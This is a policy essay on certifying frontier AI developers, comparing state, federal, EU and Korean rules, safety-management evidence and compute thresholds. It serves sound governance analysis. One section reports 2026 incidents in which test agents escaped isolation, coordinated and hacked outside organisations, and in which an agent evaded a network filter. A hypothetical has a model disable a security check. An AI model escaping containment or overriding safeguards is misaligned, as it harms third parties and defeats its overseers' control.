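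The resulting recommendations, published in November, come much closer to compulsory certification. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that licensed verifiers would turn these standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature would have to approve these measures. Their scope is also unsettled, because the governor's announcement applies the baseline standards to "all AI companies", whereas UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models.

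The most prominent federal commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Several bills in Congress would make audits or pre-release evaluations compulsory, but Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that none had become law by late November.

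One of these bills, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, goes further than the Illinois audit. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece that criticises parts of the bill, the very largest developers would have to hire verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Illinois audit doesn't include this judgement, which a real certificate would need.

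A developer can already get a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023. The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and has much the same elements as the ISM Code, plus an assessment of how the AI affects people. A private certifier examines the organisation's management system. The standard covers general AI concerns, such as data quality and transparency, but includes no method for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, so two companies' certificates can be quite different in scope.

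### The case for certifying the company

Many dangerous mistakes with AI would begin with how a company works. A team under deadline might skip a test, or a tester might find something alarming but have no authority to delay the release. Testing the finished model may not reveal either problem. An auditor of the management system can look for both, for instance by asking whether anyone has ever used their authority to stop a release.

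Certification can also start before there is a model to test. A regulator can find out before training begins whether the company has secure computers, a plan for testing and someone in charge of both. This matters because developers use new models internally before release, sometimes to help build the next one, and a rule that applies only at release does nothing about harm during that period.

A third advantage is that certification can remain useful when a model's capabilities change after training. Approval of the model itself may mean little once the developer connects it to new tools, but a certified procedure for deciding when to retest it would still apply, provided the developer follows it.

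The case for mandatory certification depends on how much of the danger comes from how developers are run. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to make a very capable model behave reliably, a well-run company could follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model. Certification would then help mostly by getting the company to notice the problem sooner and stop.

### What the 2026 incidents suggest

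In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that can act on computers by themselves. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

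Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff had misconfigured. The earliest test took place in April.

These failures look largely organisational. Barriers did not work as intended, people set up tests incorrectly, and some breaches went unnoticed for months. A safety management auditor would normally ask for a written isolation procedure, a check before each test, an alarm if an agent reaches the outside world and a record of near misses. These are like confirming that a ferry's bow doors are closed. The agents did the damage during testing, so a rule requiring approval before release would have applied too late.

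But an auditor visiting in the spring might have missed the problem. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and few auditors would have listed that as a reason for an attack on another company. OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but in September it reported that another agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The people responsible were competent, knew about the hazard and had good reason to fix it, but they still hadn't fully controlled it.

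Anthropic had also announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, well before its incidents. Certification could still be useful, since the certificate may not have covered how Anthropic isolates its tests, and nobody knows how many incidents the management system prevented. But the case suggests that an AI certificate needs to cover internal testing explicitly. The incidents are good evidence that outsiders should check how developers run their tests, but weaker evidence that the check should end in a certificate.

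### The main objections

Critics often complain that under management certification, a company learns what auditors like to read, writes it down and carries on as before. The Cayman registry's complaint about aspirational ship manuals shows that this happens even in a mature scheme. The best reply is to make auditors watch the management system in operation. An auditor could ask the developer to shut down a model during a drill, or try to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment. California's idea of keeping verifiers on site would help, though verifiers who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them.

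A more serious problem is that the standards are immature, because experts don't agree on what an adequate framework contains. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, described the consequences of deciding without a standard. By his account, federal officials were informally holding back new models in June 2026 and refused every request for a general release because they didn't know what would satisfy them.

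*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench bad policy, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. A partial answer is to certify what people understand, such as computer security, incident reporting and authority to stop a test, and to require only disclosure for the rest. The certificate would then cover less than its name implies. SB 813 also requires the state to review its criteria for verifiers regularly, which makes early mistakes less permanent.

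There may also be too few auditors. A 2025 draft of SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly (2025). The legislature dropped the requirement. Amuse on X warns that if only a few firms qualify and each appointment takes months, the shortage could act much like a ban. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated this and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market for verifiers every year.

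A shortage of auditors is a good reason to start with a handful of companies and to let newcomers operate on interim certificates, as shipping does, but it is a weaker reason to delay mandatory certification. Few people will train as auditors of frontier models until companies are required to hire them. From 2028, Illinois will test whether a requirement leads more people to train.

The cost of certification could also protect the largest companies from competition. The $2 million a year in the earlier invented example is 10% of revenue for a company earning $20 million but only 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. Some people are suspicious of big developers' support for regulation. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and Amuse on X cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists backed parts of the FRONTIER Act.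 Developers might support regulation because they care about safety, want one national rule or want to burden rivals, and their endorsements alone don't show which.

Lawmakers can spare small companies the cost of certification by exempting them, as both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act do for their audits. But a company growing towards the threshold still faces the cost just as it becomes a serious competitor. The case for an exemption also depends on small developers not being dangerous, which may become less true as training gets cheaper.

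Some supporters of independent audits worry that a certificate could give customers and regulators false assurance if the auditor checked very little or was reluctant to criticize the developer. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they get more work, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) makes the related complaint that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the developer or by vendors it selects.

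An experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on how to reduce this pressure (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

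California's expert panel recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would copy part of this design. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI developers. A second auditor can measure smoke with the same instrument, but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a developer's plan for a runaway agent is good enough.

The legal effect of a certificate also matters. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the Act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems a sensible compromise, because developers would have little reason to volunteer for an audit that counted for nothing in court, but a strong reason to find the most lenient auditor if an audit fully protected them from lawsuits.

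### What studies of certified systems have found

Researchers can measure the effects of certification most easily in workplace safety, because injuries are common enough to count. OHSAS 18001 was the leading standard for workplace safety systems until ISO 45001 began to replace it in 2018. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared changes in their injury records. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. They also found that workplaces that already had fewer injuries were more likely to become certified.

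Suppose, using invented figures, that companies that chose certification averaged 8 injuries a year before it and 6 afterwards, while uncertified companies went from 10 to 9. Injuries at the uncertified companies fell by 10%, and at that rate the certified companies would have reached 7.2 without certification. Certification therefore accounts for the fall from 7.2 to 6, or about 17%. Comparing only the final figures, 6 and 9, would overstate the reduction as a third, because the certified companies were already safer.

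Even this method can mislead. A company might seek certification because it has just hired a manager who cares about safety, and that manager would have reduced injuries without a certificate.

Other results are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria et al., 2019) found no good evidence that certified Spanish companies had better accident records than uncertified ones. *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson et al., 2007) reviewed earlier research on both voluntary and compulsory systems. Most results were favourable, but the reviewers considered the studies too few and too weak to support a recommendation either way.

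Shipping's ISM Code is an attractive case to study because certification is compulsory, so the results aren't skewed by safer companies volunteering. But because every company has to comply, researchers have no uncertified group for comparison. Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, compared accidents to Greek-flagged ships before and after the Code and found a decline in those caused by human error. Port inspections and navigation equipment were improving in the same years, so the Code may explain only part of the decline. Some ship types had to comply by 1998 and others by 2002, which might allow a better comparison, with the later group serving as a temporary control.

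Interviews suggest why the Code might work less well in practice than on paper. Bhattacharya (2012), in *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, found that managers ashore and seafarers had very different views of how the system operated. Insecure jobs and low trust discouraged seafarers from doing what the Code expects of them, such as reporting problems. Staff at an AI company may be harder to replace than a ship's crew, but they can lose a lot of money in shares if they fall out with their employer.

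There is little research on safety management in aviation, despite the industry's enthusiasm for it. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found few rigorous studies in any high-risk industry. Organisations that put real effort into their systems tended to have better safety records, but the research could not show which parts of a system mattered most. Many of the studies measured attitudes or behaviour instead of accidents, because airline crashes are too rare to compare.

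This difficulty would be worse for AI disasters. Imagine ten developers that each have a 5% chance of a serious incident in any year, so the group averages 0.5 incidents a year. If certification reduced that risk by 20%, as the American study found for injuries, the average would fall to 0.4. To distinguish that difference from chance by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 350 years of records before certification and another 350 after it. A legislature will have to rely on signs that appear sooner, such as how often tests breach their isolation and how quickly developers notice the breaches.

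Together, the studies make a moderate benefit plausible for ordinary accidents. They offer very little direct evidence about catastrophes, so the case for compulsory certification of AI developers rests more on the argument about organisations than on measured results.

### What certification would add to the alternatives

The lightest alternative to mandatory certification is disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues also defend California's disclosure law as a way to gather evidence, but they call for stronger outside evaluation. Two people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, although the report does not simply ask governments to trust the companies.

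Certification is more useful than disclosure alone when outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whether a developer does what it claims. This is often the case in AI because developers can redact material for security or commercial reasons. An annual audit would solve much of that problem. Issuing a certificate as well makes sense only if there is a standard for an adequate safety management system and the regulator will act when a developer fails to meet it.

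Pre-release review lets the government examine each important model before the public can use it. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, supports this approach. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the review to be compulsory and has argued that outside audits alone are not enough. The Trump administration has a voluntary version, under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds such reviews reasonable in principle but objects that the government has kept its framework secret.

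Thirty days is a short time to examine a model, so reviewers will depend heavily on the developer's own tests. Certification would help if the certifier had already checked how the developer runs those tests and records bad results. Certification would also cover the months of internal use before the review. If the government repeated all the tests itself, certification would add less to the review, although it could still prevent accidents during development.

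Model-by-model approval is stricter than certifying the developer, because the developer needs permission before releasing each model. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He doubts that one body could understand every risk from a general-purpose technology, and he thinks such an agency would attract political pressure from all sides. He proposes that private bodies verify safety claims instead. By contrast, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert regulator to enforce safety testing and transparency and to take responsibility for competition and data protection.

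Approval is hard to apply to updates, since a developer may change a model many times a year. A regulator could approve the first version and let a certified developer make limited changes under agreed procedures. The FAA does something similar in US aviation, delegating some checks on aircraft to manufacturers' staff. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 showed how badly this can go when the manufacturer understates the importance of a change. A similar arrangement for AI developers would therefore need a clear list of changes that the regulator must always review.

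Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could issue the certificates, and it would probably recruit technical staff more easily than a government department could. But its members would be the few companies it certifies. Certification would meaningfully constrain developers only if a public regulator could overrule the body and no single developer could threaten its funding by leaving.

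Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter framework. A charter, like a bank's, can set conditions on how a company governs itself as well as on its products. Charters give the government a great deal of power but not necessarily much information. Regular certification could supply that information, along with milder penalties than revoking the charter. A developer with a minor failing might get a three-month certificate, as British shipping companies sometimes do, while one with a serious failing might have to stop training new models until it fixed the problem. The charter law would have to specify these penalties in advance, because a government is unlikely to close a company that hospitals, banks and its own departments rely on.

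## Choosing what is certified: the company, the model or the use

A legislature that makes certification mandatory must decide whether to certify the company that develops AI, each model the company produces, or each use of a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most of the rules require similar things, such as a safety plan and risk assessments, but differ on what they govern.

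Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software firm adapts it to rank job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff. Regulators could require certification at any of these stages.

### What each certificate would cover

For a company certificate, the assessor examines how the developer runs all its AI work, including who can approve a training run and how test results reach the people who decide on a release. One certificate covers every model, even those still in training. Defining where the AI work ends is difficult for the drafter. If the developer belongs to a conglomerate that also makes phones, a carelessly drafted rule could extend the audit to phone manufacturing.

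A model certificate is more precise, because the assessor checks one model's test results and safeguards. But the assessor can't finish until the model exists, and every release needs a new assessment. A developer that updates four models every month would need 48 assessments a year. The drafter must also define when an updated model becomes a new one, which is hard because developers often build models by adjusting or combining older ones.

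To certify a use, an assessor would examine a tool at work, for instance by checking whether a hiring tool unfairly rejects good applicants. This focuses the assessment on where harm would occur, and a company that uses the same model to write recipes would not need a certificate. But the underlying model might also be able to help someone break into computer systems, and an assessor of hiring software has no reason to test for that. There is also no use to certify while the developer is still training the model.

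### The case for certifying the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should focus more on large developers than on particular models or uses. Ball wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar at Yale, before entering government.

They point out that some dangers have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable training method badly, and a foreign government might steal it and build powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

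Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret data about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such data. Each might pass an assessment by itself, but someone with access to both could combine the weaker model's data with the agent's capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. US regulators approve drugs one by one, and what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug rarely makes it more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's controls can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A model that runs on its developer's computers resembles the bank's product, since the developer can change it at any time. The comparison with banking works less well for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even an excellent management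 system gives a developer little control over a model it has already published, so checking the model before publication matters more.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that use-based rules would be lighter. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected access to things like jobs and loans. They suggest that an employer might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good objection to a broadly drafted bill but a weaker one to use-based scope in general, since a narrower list of uses could leave out the advertisement. Their other objection, which is harder to fix by narrowing the list, is that if a model learns in training to deceive people, the companies that use it will probably be unable to detect or fix the problem.

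Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn that an auditor who examines only a model can misjudge the risk from the organisation around it, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. Their support is not entirely independent, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors.

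The case for a rule aimed at large developers is weakest if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies, which the rule will miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good solution to this, but they think the leading companies would need their own rules even then.

### Separating AI from the rest of the company

California's expert panel is more sceptical of company-level tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that the usual measures of a company, such as its number of employees, may not separate its AI work from everything else it does. Such a test could cover a huge company in another industry even if it is only experimenting with AI. It could also miss the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the panel cites as a small company with very influential models, and even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by headcount.

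This objection concerns how a rule selects companies, so a drafter can accept it and still certify companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. It would not cover a supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales that spends $20 million on AI. Accountants would still have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as AI research, and the rule would miss a developer that builds powerful models cheaply.

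The drafter can also use models to select which companies the law covers, then regulate each company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, but would cover the developer's practices generally. They consider this a reasonable intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of measuring models. The US state laws already come close to this approach by combining training compute with revenue. It seems the most practical approach for certification, because it excludes a conglomerate that has never trained a frontier model, however large.

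Once a conglomerate is in scope, the law should say which parts of it the certificate covers. A sensible minimum would be every team that trains, tests, stores or runs the models, the senior managers above them, and any shared services the AI work relies on, such as the group's computer security team. A compulsory scheme that let each company set this boundary itself, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, would encourage companies to leave out their riskiest work.

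### The EU's duty follows the use

The EU's AI Act instead requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system with at least 13 elements (European Commission, *Article 17*, online edition of the current text). These include procedures for testing before, during and after development, for handling data and for reporting serious incidents, as well as a record of what managers and other staff are responsible for.

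Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk mostly because of its use. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A three-person startup that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore needs a quality management system. Article 17 does not require one from a company just for developing a general-purpose model, even if it spends billions doing so, although the Act has separate rules for the most capable models. A provider's size affects only how elaborate its arrangements must be, and a small provider must still achieve the same level of protection.

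The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone these duties, which had been due in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment arrangements. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

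As with medical devices, a notified body assesses the quality management system only in some cases.

| High-risk AI | Who assesses the quality management system | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied EU-recognised technical standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
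| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The firm that sells the hiring tool would therefore check its own system, following the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The European Commission's *Article 43* allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to these other uses later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

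Companies will also get more guidance on what makes a system adequate. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, a draft standard from October 2025 that turns Article 17 into detailed requirements. Once the EU formally recognises the standard, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers.

A provider can normally choose the notified body that assesses its system. The Omnibus also makes an exception worth copying. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires an outside assessment, the EU's AI Office takes charge and the Commission assigns the notified body. The provider still pays, but it can't look for a lenient assessor.

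### When the duty begins

A certification duty could begin when a developer plans a training run, when training starts, when its staff begin using the model, or when outsiders get access. Many existing controls apply at the last stage. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU Act applies to general-purpose models through the companies that place them on the market. The US government's informal holds on new models also apply at release.

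Suppose the law requires a certificate before a model is released, and a developer finishes training a model in March that it plans to release in September. From March, the model writes code for the developer's own systems and helps design its successor. In May, it switches off a security check that was slowing its work, and thieves exploit this to steal the developer's research. The developer has broken no certification rule, because the release is still four months away. If the developer then releases only the successor, the duty never applies to the first model.

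Starting the duty at internal use would close most of this gap. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and a developer could argue that testing isn't use, so the rule would also have to cover any test in which a model can act on computers. Even then, it would miss the OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training, which is a good reason for the duty to begin before training.

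A duty that begins before training can't depend on test results or user numbers. A developer can estimate training compute before a run, but it gets test results only after development and learns how many people use the model only after deployment. Bommasani and colleagues call this problem "determination time".

Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, "plans to spend", covers a company before it spends the money, but plans change and a developer could avoid writing them down. A drafter could rely on firmer evidence, such as a board-approved budget or a signed contract for computing. A newcomer that crosses the spending threshold unexpectedly could get an interim certificate.

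### Which companies in the chain to bind

The hiring tool example already involves a developer, a modifier (the software firm) and a deployer (the supermarket chain). There may also be a host, a cloud company whose computers run the model. The EU Act places most duties on the "provider", which Springlex's *Article 17 Quality management system* defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The software firm is therefore the provider of the hiring tool, even if it pays a contractor to do the work.

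It makes sense to put each safety management duty on the company that controls the hazard. The developer decides how to train, test and guard the model, so it is the natural holder of the certificate. The supermarket chain controls how much its managers rely on the rankings, but it can't inspect the model's training. Requiring every deployer to be certified would cover a vast number of ordinary businesses and do little to prevent a catastrophe.

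It is harder to decide whether certification should cover companies that modify another developer's model. Most train the model to use a trade's vocabulary or a company's preferred tone, but a few train it to stop refusing to help with weapons. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want different obligations for the original developer and the modifier. One option is to require certification only of modifiers that remove important safeguards or add dangerous capabilities, though lawmakers would then need a way to identify them. Measuring how much computation modifiers used would help only partly, since removing safeguards can take little computation.

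A host knows little about how a customer's model was trained, but it can keep records, report suspicious activity and shut the model down. Regulators could require hosts to do these things without requiring them to be certified. These duties would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because the original developer can't shut down someone else's copy. They would not cover people who run a model on their own machines.

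The drafter should also expect companies to move work between subsidiaries. An AI rule could follow the ISM Code's definition of "the Company" and apply to whoever decides how to train, test and release the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that US banking law already has tests for companies under common control. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. They are probably right about the current leaders, but less so about a new developer with a complicated investor structure.

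### A pair of certificates for AI

Shipping rules require separate certificates for the company and each ship, and the EU already has a similar arrangement for some AI. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body approves the provider's quality management system and audits it periodically. It also examines each AI system's technical documents and issues a certificate for that system.

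This second certificate covers whether the product meets the Act's requirements, whereas a ship's certificate covers how the ship is managed. For frontier models, certifying management seems more realistic. Nobody can yet certify with much confidence that a very capable model is safe, but an assessor can confirm that the developer ran the required tests, that the right people saw the results and that the promised safeguards are in place.

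A design for frontier developers might look like this:

| | Developer certificate | Model certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's AI work as a whole | One model, or a family of closely related models |
| Needed before | The first covered training run | Staff use the model for real work, or outsiders get access |
| Main evidence | Security, authority to stop work, test procedures, incident records | Proof that the developer followed those procedures for this model |
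| New check | Every year, and after a serious incident | After a major change, such as new tools or weaker safeguards |
| Ends when | It expires or the certifier withdraws it | The model no longer matches the conditions on the certificate |

Because a model certificate comes after training, the developer certificate has to cover what happens during training and testing. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar schedule for audits, with periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of things that can change daily.

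The two certificates make the problem of deciding what counts as a new model easier to manage, but they don't remove it. For documents that describe how a model should behave, Ball and Ramakrishnan would let developers draw the boundaries between models themselves, provided that an up-to-date document covers every public model. Model certificates could work in the same way. The developer with four models would then hold four certificates and record most of its 48 yearly updates as minor changes. The certifier should approve the boundaries, though, or a developer could use one certificate for very different models. It would also be useful to follow Annex VII, which lets the notified body approve a smaller change by adding a supplement to the existing certificate.

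In shipping, when a company loses its certificate, its ships lose theirs too. Applying the same rule to AI would shut down every model a developer runs, including those that had caused no trouble. A more usable version would immediately stop new training runs and releases, and let the regulator decide which existing models could keep running under supervision.

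## Setting the threshold by training compute, money or users

If developers need a certificate before their first covered training run, the scope rule has to use a measure they can work out before training starts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes useful criteria from a draft of what became the state's main frontier AI law. Under that draft, the Attorney General would redefine the covered developers by regulation and would have to consider how early developers could tell whether the law covered them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had used much the same criteria a month earlier. These criteria don't address how well a measure tracks danger, so the drafter has to judge that separately.

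### The thresholds in current laws and bills

The three US state laws on frontier AI use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. In California, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Mondaq notes that New York and Illinois also use 10^26. New York's RAISE Act originally measured developers' spending on computing, but amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test.

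South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to maintain a risk management system. This is much like a safety management system without the certificate. The decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, with no revenue test. The system must also be among the most advanced and capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, Korean officials said that no existing model met all the conditions. The conditions beyond compute give the government some discretion but make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the Act covers it.

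The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with thresholds for revenue and AI development spending, both totalled over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The revenue threshold for the "large" tier averages about $17 million a year, so the tier can include companies with much lower revenue than the state laws require for their heavier duties.

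The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead authors, is now rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary of the new version on 19 November, but not the full text. Under it, state laws that protect the public more strongly would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the thresholds. Trahan's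 Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It adds a second test, which a developer meets with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual spending on AI research and development above $1 billion. Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the bill an early, private draft and describes its scope using the framework's figures.

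| Law or proposal | Training compute | Further test for the main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | The same | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | The same | Signed on 6 July 2026; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
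| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 or more | Among the most advanced systems, with possible serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Introduced on 23 July 2026; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | The same |
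| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No change reported | No change reported | Summary released on 19 November 2026; full text unreleased |
| Anthropic framework | Over 10^25 | Annual AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research and development spending over $1 billion | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic draft bill | Reportedly follows the framework | Reportedly follows the framework | Private draft |

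### Training compute

Besides using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a developer can calculate training compute from its hardware. Suppose 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 10^26 operations

A developer has to settle most of these figures before training, because it needs to book the chips. The company that rents the chips to the developer can check the hardware calculation without seeing the model, and a regulator can check whether the two methods agree. Other outsiders can only estimate, since developers of leading models now rarely publish the figures.

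Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. But compute is a poor measure of what a model learned. A badly designed training run uses as many operations as a good one of the same size, and a model trained on biological data can be dangerous with much less compute. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA sequences and released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By the rule of thumb, that took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the threshold in the state laws. Its developers considered the risk serious enough to exclude viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data.

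SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained on broad data and designed for general output, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring a specialised model under these laws. This narrow scope is reasonable for a law about general-purpose developers, but specialised biology laboratories would need a separate rule.

### Whether compute is still the best first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the main case for compute. They argued that it was the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They recommended it only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would go through tests and risk assessments, whose results would help determine which precautions the developer had to take.

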